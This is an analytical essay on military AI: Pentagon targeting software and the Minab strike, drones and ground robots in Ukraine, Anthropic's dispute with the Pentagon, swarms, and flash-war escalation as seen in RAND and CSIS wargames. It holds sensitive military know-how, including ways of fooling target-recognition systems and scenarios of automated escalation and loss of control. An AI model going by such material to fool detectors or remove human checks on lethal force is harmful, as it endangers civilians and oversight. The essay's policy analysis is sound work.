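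A person selected the target, so this weapon is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It would become autonomous if engineers replaced its tracking program with one that searches for any tank, even if they kept the same camera, computer and explosive. Klare (2026) notes in *AI Goes to War* that many analysts think the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives the armed forces too much leeway.

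Terminal guidance is popular because it seems to work. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that such software had raised the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Those are wartime estimates, and nobody can run a proper trial at the front. Both armies also use drones that trail a long optical fibre, which can't be jammed and so reduces the need for autonomy, but the fibre adds weight and can snag.

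Russia's Lancet, which pilots originally steered by video, is harder to classify. Russian footage has shown a marker fixed on the target during the final dive, which looks like terminal guidance. But a video that begins with the marker already in place can't show whether a person or the drone chose the target. Two American officials told The New York Times in April 2026 that Russia was building Lancets that could circle and pick targets by themselves. The Times described this as an experiment, so it isn't evidence that most Lancets worked that way. Ukrainian military intelligence made a stronger claim in June 2025 about another Russian drone, the V2U, saying it could find and select targets on its own. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound reckless, though its specialists had also taken the drones apart.

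Ukrainian engineers can build drones that select targets too, and Ukraine has begun sharing its battlefield data with Palantir and other companies to train AI systems. Some developers are unconvinced, including Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Public evidence from 2026 indicates that drones that complete an attack on a target chosen by a person are common in Ukraine. Drones that choose their own targets also exist but are much less well documented.

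### For and against letting software choose

Supporters of AI targeting first argue that people have too much imagery to review, so they can miss a launcher or a school bus. Unwatched drone footage led to Maven, and in 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

Minab can even serve as an argument for more AI. One tool had detected the changes at the school, and another had displayed warnings. If somebody had connected the first tool to the database and made the warnings impossible to skip, the children might be alive. CSET found that the main obstacle to using decision-support systems for work such as ammunition supply was access to data, much of it in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that only one unit used. Data scattered in this way can also leave targeters unaware that a building is a school.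 Shanahan told the Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model is "your biggest challenge".

Software can also keep better records of who approved a target, when, and which pictures were on the screen, though these records help the public only if the military releases them. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake at Minab had happened, which suggests that the records were good.

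The claim about precision is weaker. A precise missile reduces the harm to people near a target, but it doesn't help people inside a building that was put on the target list by mistake. The number of wrong strikes can also rise even as accuracy improves. If AI cuts the share of wrong targets from 4 percent to 2 percent, and an air force then strikes 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes goes up from 4 to 20.

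The legal objection doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a school as civilian if there is doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Keaten's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that in September the UN-backed mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding also covered a strike in Lamerd that the mission said killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

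AI may make this duty stricter. Analysts would once have needed years to compare every entry in a database of thousands with a new satellite image. Software can now do most of that work quickly, so a military would find it much harder to argue that the check wasn't feasible. Amnesty International wants investigators to examine how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. Investigators should also examine where the military could have used AI but didn't.

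The moral objections are mostly about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. Requiring human approval provides someone to blame, but that person may have had little power to prevent the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An officer with 20 seconds and an outdated file would be an example. Blaming the officer would be partly fair, but the people who set the pace and let staff skip the warnings had more control over the result.

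Some critics also object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. They think someone about to die is owed a decision by another human being. I find this more persuasive for a drone that hunts for people than for Maven, although a human who approves a target every 20 seconds gives little thought to each one.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, whose model was inside Maven, was the first company to run its most advanced models on classified networks. Pentagon officials say it first presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. After months of argument, two restrictions remained, on the mass surveillance of Americans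 and on fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance and that its unmanned weapons would stay under human oversight. So the two sides largely agreed on what the military should do, but disagreed about who had the right to decide. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how it may fire Raytheon's missiles.

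The point about democratic control is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a technology company. The comparison is weaker as engineering, because a missile does roughly the same thing every time and the buyer can test it thoroughly. A language model can be used for thousands of purposes, and its maker may know better than the buyer which of them it handles badly. A company is also free not to sell. The Pentagon could have bought another model without punishing Anthropic, and the dispute went to court because the Pentagon responded so severely.

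Trump's order to stop using Claude came the day before the war began, but American forces used the model against Iran anyway, as Anthropic mentioned when it sued in March. It was odd to rely on Claude in a bombing campaign if it was too dangerous to have in the supply chain, but replacing it was slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that his department had depended on a single AI company and couldn't easily switch on others inside classified systems.

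By mid-August the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, but the ban was less consistent elsewhere. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, then within a month told them to stand by. The National Security Agency was still using Mythos, a later Anthropic model very good at finding weaknesses in software, on what officials called an experimental basis.

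The courts were also divided. In August a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

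Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have kept Claude out of the strike on Minab. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was over weapons without human oversight, which the Pentagon said it didn't plan to use. In Maven, which the Pentagon was already using with Anthropic's agreement, a human approves each target.

### Caution from senior officers

Some military commanders are wary too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people were confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasts his caution with Hegseth's demand for systems "without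 ideological constraints".

Bradley did not reject the technology, and other officers at the conference were enthusiastic about its routine uses. Andrew Krogman, the command's senior enlisted man, saw AI taking over administrative tasks. Lieutenant General Michael Conley had told Congress that same month that his airmen used AI during the Iran war to produce lower-classification versions of top secret intelligence within seconds, so that drone operators could read them. A mistake in that process could expose a source, but that is less serious than misidentifying a building as a target.

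Shanahan, who is retired and has less to lose, was blunter. He told the Post that anyone who thinks AI will "magically solve the fog and friction of war is lying to you". He said that as the pressure to find targets grows, there have to be checks to catch the wrong ones.

Stanley, however, told a conference in September that the way the military had always done things was "the most risky course of action". By that month, every American combatant command was using Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to supplies and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Stanley has a point about printouts and spreadsheets, but the military has also always checked targets before bombing them.

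Helen Toner, who runs CSET, told AP that the public often underestimates how cautious the American military is with new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and civilian deaths. That is probably true of most commanders. The officials who skipped the warnings about Minab presumably wanted the same and had no reason to want to hit a school, but they were in a hurry.

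## Machines that fight without rest and combat that is harder to predict

The New York Times wrote that military AI "does not need to pause, eat, drink or sleep", and officials told the paper that it would make battles faster and more unpredictable. Endurance and unpredictability are separate claims, since a machine could fight around the clock and still do exactly what its owners expect. The best evidence on endurance comes from Ukraine, while the evidence on unpredictability comes mostly from laboratories and wargames.

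### Why armies pause

Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that people awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. Armies therefore work in shifts. They need three soldiers to keep one sentry alert at all times, and after days or weeks they have to replace the whole unit with fresh troops.

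Armies also stop when they run out of supplies, even if their drivers never sleep. In late August 1944, George Patton's tanks halted in eastern France for lack of fuel while the German army retreated ahead of them.

A robot doesn't need sleep or food, but it still needs energy, ammunition and repairs. In Ukraine its main advantage is that nobody has to travel to the front to relieve it. Drones watch the roads so closely that rotations, supply runs and evacuations can be as dangerous as direct combat, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026).

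### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The best-known case is a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, which held a Ukrainian position for 45 days in 2025 without infantry beside it. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news site, reported in *Our terminator* (2025) that the robot's fire suppressed every Russian attempt to break through. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), drones overhead spotted Russian soldiers and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun, so the robot didn't choose its own targets.

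The robot also needed regular servicing. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026) recounts an interview in which the unit's commander said his crew serviced it every two days. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. If the gun was out of action during servicing, it was unavailable for about 8 percent of the operation at the first rate and 4 percent at the second. It may have been unavailable for longer, since Khomenko, a news writer at the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes "daily duty cycles". Three soldiers taking turns could have manned the gun continuously, but they would have been in danger the whole time.

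All these accounts rely on the unit or its parent corps, and the unit was raising money from the public for more robots. The claim is believable, but nobody has published a Russian account, so it is hard to know how determined the attacks were.

Most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) counts more than 100,000 front-line missions from January to 20 August, or about one every three and a half minutes, day and night. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, only 2 percent of the robots' tasks are combat. Missions are still becoming more frequent. The August figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* works out to one every 1.8 minutes.

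The fleet operates continuously, even though each robot spends time idle. According to the Lowy Institute, one unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month. The robot was moving for 88.5 hours, about an eighth of the month.

Supply robots may do more than armed ones to reduce pauses in combat, because a position that keeps getting ammunition can keep fighting. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. But they are slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, one took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 kilometres away, an average of 2 kilometres an hour over the round trip. In another rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh brought a trapped soldier home. At the usual price of $10,000 to $30,000 each, the six would have cost $60,000 to $180,000, which most armies would probably pay to avoid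 sending six rescue teams.

### What still stops a robot

Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who once drove bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan, lists other problems in an article for the Modern War Institute. Russian jamming and interference from Ukraine's own equipment break the radio link. Slow satellite connections can give the operator poor video. Mud, mines and rough ground wear out tracks and motors, so Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people close to the front.

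| Cause of a pause | Soldiers in a trench | A ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Shifts, then relief by fresh troops | Operators change shifts, usually in a shelter |
| Supplies | Food, water and ammunition | Batteries and ammunition |
| Damage | Evacuation and perhaps months of recovery | Hours in a workshop, or a new robot |
| Jamming | They lose their radios but can still shoot | It may stop responding |

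Ukraine also has too few people to operate these machines. According to *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026), at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front in some sectors. Ground robots also need skilled operators. An official told Washington Technology it was a misconception that any aerial drone pilot could simply sit down and drive one.

Thermal cameras let drones find targets at night, so darkness no longer gives soldiers much of a break, though bad weather still can. In November 2025, Russian troops drove into Pokrovsk in thick fog, which hid them from Ukrainian drones. Soldiers now have a reason to wait for fog as they once waited for nightfall, and drone fighting may pause in one place while infantry fighting starts in another.

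So far, ground robots have been better at helping thinly manned lines hold than at sustaining attacks. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an all-robot assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

### Could replaceable machines prolong a war?

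Diplomats often negotiate without a lull in the fighting, so combat that never pauses may not leave them much less time to stop it. Heavy fighting continued throughout the two years of Korean armistice talks that began in July 1951, and Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul three times in 2025 while their armies fought on. Small local truces are more likely to become rarer. Commanders sometimes agree to stop shooting so that both sides can collect their wounded, and they have less reason to do so if robots can fetch the wounded under fire.

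A stronger argument is that replaceable machines could keep a war going after an army would otherwise have run out of people. Suppose an army can fight until its losses exceed its recruits by 100,000. If it loses 10,000 soldiers a month and recruits 5,000, it can fight for 20 months. Ukraine's General Staff reports that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 percent, according to Rivero. A 30 percent cut would lower this army's losses to 7,000 a month and its net loss to 2,000, so it could fight for 50 months, two and a half times as long. If it fought to the end, its total losses would also rise, from 200,000 to 350,000.

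Ukraine may still be better off with robots, because the alternative to a longer war may be defeat for an outnumbered defender. Machines could also shorten a war by convincing the attacker that it can't win. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in February that Ukraine wanted to inflict more than 200 Russian casualties per square kilometre, a rate he thought would make further advances impossible. By his count, Russian losses in the Donetsk region had reached 156 per square kilometre.

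RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly by improving a state's prospects of success and partly by lowering the economic cost. It uses game theory to model two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. The model covers the decision to start a war, but autonomous weapons would probably also make a war cheaper to continue.

The limit would then be how many machines a country can build or buy. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and Fedorov said the country would acquire 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). RAND researchers argue that AI favours large numbers of cheap machines over a few expensive ones, according to ScienceBlog. In such a war, a drone factory would be a more valuable target than a trench, and its workers would be in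 more danger.

### Where surprises come from

A program trained to identify tanks learns whatever patterns distinguished them from everything else in its training pictures, and it can fail when those patterns change. In 2018 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed that an image-recognition program could mistake a school bus lying on its side for a snowplough. Newer programs are much better, but objects that nobody has photographed before keep appearing in war. In 2024 Russian crews began welding metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. A program trained on earlier pictures might have mistaken one of these tanks for a farm building.

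An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a test in which engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot missed them because it had learned to recognize marines who were walking. Engineers could add somersaults to the training data, but the marines would think of something else. Such tricks may become more common, since *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from RAND, recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

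Two weapons that each work perfectly can still behave in ways their owners don't expect when they meet. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same book about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent per round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Similarly, if two rival drones were each ordered to stay 50 metres above any unknown aircraft, both would climb until they reached their limits. Either air force could test its own drone for years without seeing this interaction.

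### Swarms

The drones in a swarm interact with one another in many ways at once, even before they meet an enemy. In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds made a convincing flock of simulated birds with three rules: don't crowd your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and steer towards the middle of the group. No bird led the flock or tracked its overall shape. Engineers like this approach for drones because the enemy can't stop the swarm by shooting down its leader, and each drone needs to communicate only with those nearby. But the swarm's behaviour can be hard to predict because nobody programs it directly.

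In a hypothetical swarm of 100 attack drones, each drone turns back after it sees a certain number of others do so, and that number depends on its battery. One drone turns back immediately, another after seeing one turn back, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each retreat triggers the next, until all 100 have turned back. If the drone that was waiting for one other had a slightly fuller battery, it would wait for two instead. The first drone would still turn back, but none of the others would follow, and 99 would continue the attack. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical crowd doesn't.

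Public tests have shown more about coordination than about this kind of surprise. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, which flew in formation and adjusted when drones joined or left. A Chinese company flew 119 drones together in 2017, beating the 67 flown at an air show the previous year. In 2021, a Raytheon operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones in an American exercise. The next year, researchers at Zhejiang University in China reported that ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest using only their own sensors and computers, a harder task than holding a formation in open sky.

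None of these tests set the swarm against a capable enemy trying to jam and deceive it. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the arms maker Norinco presented a brigade of armoured vehicles and drones under AI control, but only as a trade display. Two American officials told the Times that China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that warfare would probably shift to swarming over the next several decades.

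### RAND's robot vehicles and later trials

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, compared remote control with full autonomy. They adapted a commercial tabletop game so that an American company (perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers) could fight a Russian one. In the first game, people steered the Americans' robotic combat vehicles remotely. In the second, set in the 2030s, the vehicles drove and fought by themselves. The rules let the Russian side use countermeasures such as jamming.

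The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that autonomous and crewed vehicles did not, and the enemy could easily exploit them. Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are*, points out that the Russian side could disable the robots without hitting them by destroying the crewed vehicles that controlled them. Players often sent the robots ahead as bait. They also changed how they used the robots as they discussed what the machines could and couldn't do, which suggests that a commander who doesn't understand a robot will use it badly.

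The experiment consisted of only two games, and the researchers had written the effects of jamming into the rules. The Russian force could also stay still, partly because there was relatively little surveillance and artillery fire. In Ukraine, drones would quickly find a stationary force. Still, the result gives armies a reason to reduce human control, because a vehicle that needs no radio link is harder to jam. The journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence*, notes that the US Army did not plan to let vehicles attack without human intervention.

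Other trials have had encouraging results for robots but provide little evidence about autonomy. In nearly a dozen computer-simulated battles, 40 soldiers with drones and ground robots repeatedly beat 120 defenders without losing anyone, according to Breaking Defense (2019). After a field exercise in Germany, an official said that robots gave the opposing force "more problems than they can reasonably solve in a short timeline" (Breaking Defense, 2022). But in the Army's field experiments with robotic combat vehicles, each machine still had a human driver and gunner, according to Breaking Defense. The robots acted much more freely in simulations.

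No trial has shown that battlefield surprises would lead to a larger war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that claims that AI is destabilising rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause a major war, including accidents and loss of control, and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. They expect leaders to manage crises as they usually have, with nuclear deterrence and human oversight limiting the danger.

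### Steadier than a frightened soldier

People are unpredictable too. Unlike machines, they can panic, take revenge or become careless after a night without sleep. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

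This is a good argument for using machines in tasks that engineers can test thoroughly, such as shooting down missiles at sea. Even there, automated defences have sometimes hit the wrong aircraft. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that these cases may help explain how more advanced systems could fail.

But consistency can make failures larger. If 100 sentries each have a 5 percent chance of falling for a trick, and their mistakes are independent, the trick will fool about five of them. If 100 robots run the same program and see the same thing, the trick may fool all of them or none. An enemy that finds a successful trick can use it along the whole front until engineers change the software.

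## How machine speed can escalate a conflict before people can intervene

Strategists call it accidental escalation when a dispute gets worse through an act nobody ordered, such as a faulty program firing on a patrol boat that the program's owners meant to leave alone. Inadvertent escalation happens when the other side takes a deliberate act as more serious than it was meant to be. For example, a navy might send drones towards a rival's fleet to watch it, and the rival might think an attack is starting.

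Better testing can prevent malfunctions, but two militaries can still misunderstand each other when their equipment works. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes a scenario set around 2030. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive back a Russian invasion of the Baltics. NATO only wants to win the conventional battle. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same networks, so Moscow could conclude that NATO is trying to destroy its nuclear weapons, and use them while it still can.

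Human commanders could cause both kinds of escalation without AI. The new worry is that machines could go through many rounds of either before anyone understood what was happening.

### The flash war argument

People who worry about this call it a "flash war", after the "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that trading programs make worse. Suppose two rival navies have uncrewed ships in the same strait, and each has given its ships rules that its officers consider defensive:

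1. Ship A's navigation radar sweeps across ship B, whose software mistakes it for a targeting radar.
2. Ship B jams the radar, as its rules require when someone targets it.
3. Ship A's software treats jamming as preparation for an attack. It switches on its targeting radar and alerts the ships nearby, which do the same.
4. Ship B's software detects several targeting radars and fires at the nearest.
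5. Ship A's group returns fire.

If each response takes 2 seconds, ship B fires about six seconds after the original mistake. If an officer needed a minute to understand the first alert, the fighting would start before they had finished. At that pace, the two sides would exchange 150 responses in five minutes. If people took ten minutes over each response, 150 would take 25 hours, which is enough time for someone to call the other side.

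As in Richardson's equations, whether an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side reacts, not on speed alone. If every response is 5 percent weaker than the one before, the exchange dies out, and fast machines end it sooner than people would. If every response is 1 percent stronger, the responses are about four and a half times as strong after 150 rounds. At 5 percent, they would be about 1,500 times as strong, but the ships would run out of missiles long before then.

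Governments might choose rules that make an exchange escalate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten their defence policies to look tough in negotiations and program the new red lines into their drones. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond automatically, and their response crosses a more serious line set by the first side. The scenario ends with the death of almost all humans, which takes many more assumptions, but its premise that leaders want to look tough is realistic.

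Machines may also be hard to stop once they start. Laird points out that a commander who reduces attacks to signal restraint may be facing weapons programmed to exploit every opening. Those weapons could respond to the lull by advancing.

*‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) extends the argument to nuclear war. In its scenario, each country's threat-assessment computers misread the other's movements and order preparations to retaliate, and those preparations then confirm the other side's fears.

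### RAND's wargame

The best-known evidence for the argument is the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of AI systems. Some of these were weapons, and others advised commanders. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to show resolve. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the events in order:

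1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
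3. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and used drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
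6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

China let AI make many decisions but still had crews in its vessels, while the United States and Japan mostly had people make the decisions and sent machines into danger. RAND considered the Chinese combination much more likely to lead to escalation, because the other side struggled to understand the AI's decisions and any counterattack killed Chinese sailors. But the American and Japanese approach let China decide when to escalate, so a military that wants to win might not copy it.

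RAND says that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the wargame. In the Sasakawa account, however, confusion matters more than speed. The Americans didn't understand the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship was a small step. The Americans and Japanese also had time to decide that China's behaviour had become unacceptable before they sank the submarine. The game is therefore better evidence that AI can confuse an opponent than that it can start a war within minutes.

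The RAND result also comes from only one game, and one escalation in one game is statistically compatible with a true escalation rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. War on the Rocks argues that a game played once or twice is valuable as much for how and why the players decide as for what they decide. RAND called its study exploratory and recommended trying more scenarios.

### The CSIS games

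In early 2023 CSIS ran two games designed as an experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, acted for a fictional Green State. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

CSIS divided the players at random into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how capable it was. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it. Unknown to the players, CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever they did:

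| Round | What Purple did | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put pressure on Orange in a crisis | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options |
| 2 | Struck an airfield and a naval base, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's network of sensors, computers and weapons to attack |
| 3 | Struck across the region, hitting Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases | The same, with a nuclear threat hanging over them |

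In the first round, the two groups applied about equal pressure. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military options alone. The groups also gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds.

The two groups did differ in some ways. In the first round, the group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest options ten times, while the other group chose them four times. The group that didn't know chose middling options more often (60 percent of its choices, compared with 36 percent), partly to test what Purple could do. In the third round it also hit back significantly harder, though without using nuclear weapons. Its players argued that a strong blow might end the fighting sooner.

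CSIS concluded that AI does not by itself make a crisis more dangerous, and it doubted that flash wars were likely. But its experiment didn't test a flash war, because two automated systems never responded to each other. People made every decision for Green, with time to discuss it, and Purple's moves were fixed. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games can't show whether a rival without it would have been safer. Judging by the percentages, each group had only about 13 people, so CSIS could easily have missed a real difference.

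CSIS also argued that a learning program would rarely predict war, because wars are rare in its training data. That is reasonable for a program that estimates the chance of war, but it doesn't apply to ship B, which makes no such estimate and follows a fixed rule to jam any radar that seems to target it.

The games are more useful as evidence about people. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders. Some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that helped it make decisions, so that Purple couldn't retaliate at machine speed. The third round suggests that secrecy about AI could make a war worse once it has begun.

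### A market crash, two lost aircraft and a false alarm

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock futures. The program sold more whenever other people traded more, regardless of the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume of trading and made the program sell faster. Within minutes American shares lost about a trillion dollars. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier levels.

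*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this crash to what could happen when autonomous weapons fight each other. The comparison fits in one respect, because the damage came from how the programs interacted, as it did with the two Amazon booksellers' pricing software. The crash also shows that a very short pause can break such a loop.

Regulators responded to the 2010 crash by halting trading for five minutes in any major share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard. An exchange can stop everyone at once because all the orders pass through its computers. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the crash, but militaries cannot undo a missile strike.

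The Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how automation can kill the wrong people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the three airmen aboard (CNAS, 2017). In the first case, the software mistook the Tornado for a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In the second case, ten days later, another false missile track appeared. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready.

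*Machine Failing* (2024) presents the shootdowns as an example of accidents that begin with flaws in how the military buys and develops software. On that view, blaming the crews overlooks decisions that other people made years earlier. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the same cases to argue that automation can remove some human errors while introducing new ones.

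Neither shootdown led to a wider conflict, because the victims were on the same side as the battery. Britain had no system that would retaliate automatically, and its officers could ask the Americans what had happened. Shooting down a Russian jet would have been more dangerous. The closest thing to an escalation loop came between the two shootdowns, when instruments in an American F-16 warned its pilot that a radar had locked on. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt and the exchange ended there.

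The third precedent is a false alarm that a Soviet officer chose not to trust. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow. The system eventually reported five missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and according to Scharre's book *Army of None*, the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket exhaust.

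Nuclear war might have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, but perhaps less easily than Horowitz suggests. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and the officers and leaders above him could have doubted the warning too. Klare's claim that machines are not capable of such doubts is too strong, since engineers could program a computer to require confirmation from radar or to treat a warning of only five missiles as suspect. They would have more trouble listing every other reason for doubt in advance.

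People don't always do better than machines. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though their computer's information was correct. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* praises human judgment in three Cold War crises, including Petrov's, but warns against assuming that people will always show restraint.

Petrov also had time to wait. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and he told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing had happened. He could not have waited that long for a missile that arrives in five minutes.

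### When faster decisions matter

Faster decisions shorten only part of an attack. If a drone needs 40 minutes to reach its target and officers take 10 minutes to approve the strike, the attack takes 50 minutes. Software that decides in 1 second cuts that to about 40 minutes, a fifth less. The Chinese researchers' warning about a 90-second American nuclear decision also concerns only the time taken to decide.

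The table shows the same calculation for other weapons, based on Klare's figures for missiles and the assumption that a jamming signal takes effect within a second.

| Action | Time after the decision | Total if people take 10 minutes | Total if software takes 1 second | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 20% |
| Intercontinental missile attack | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 25% |
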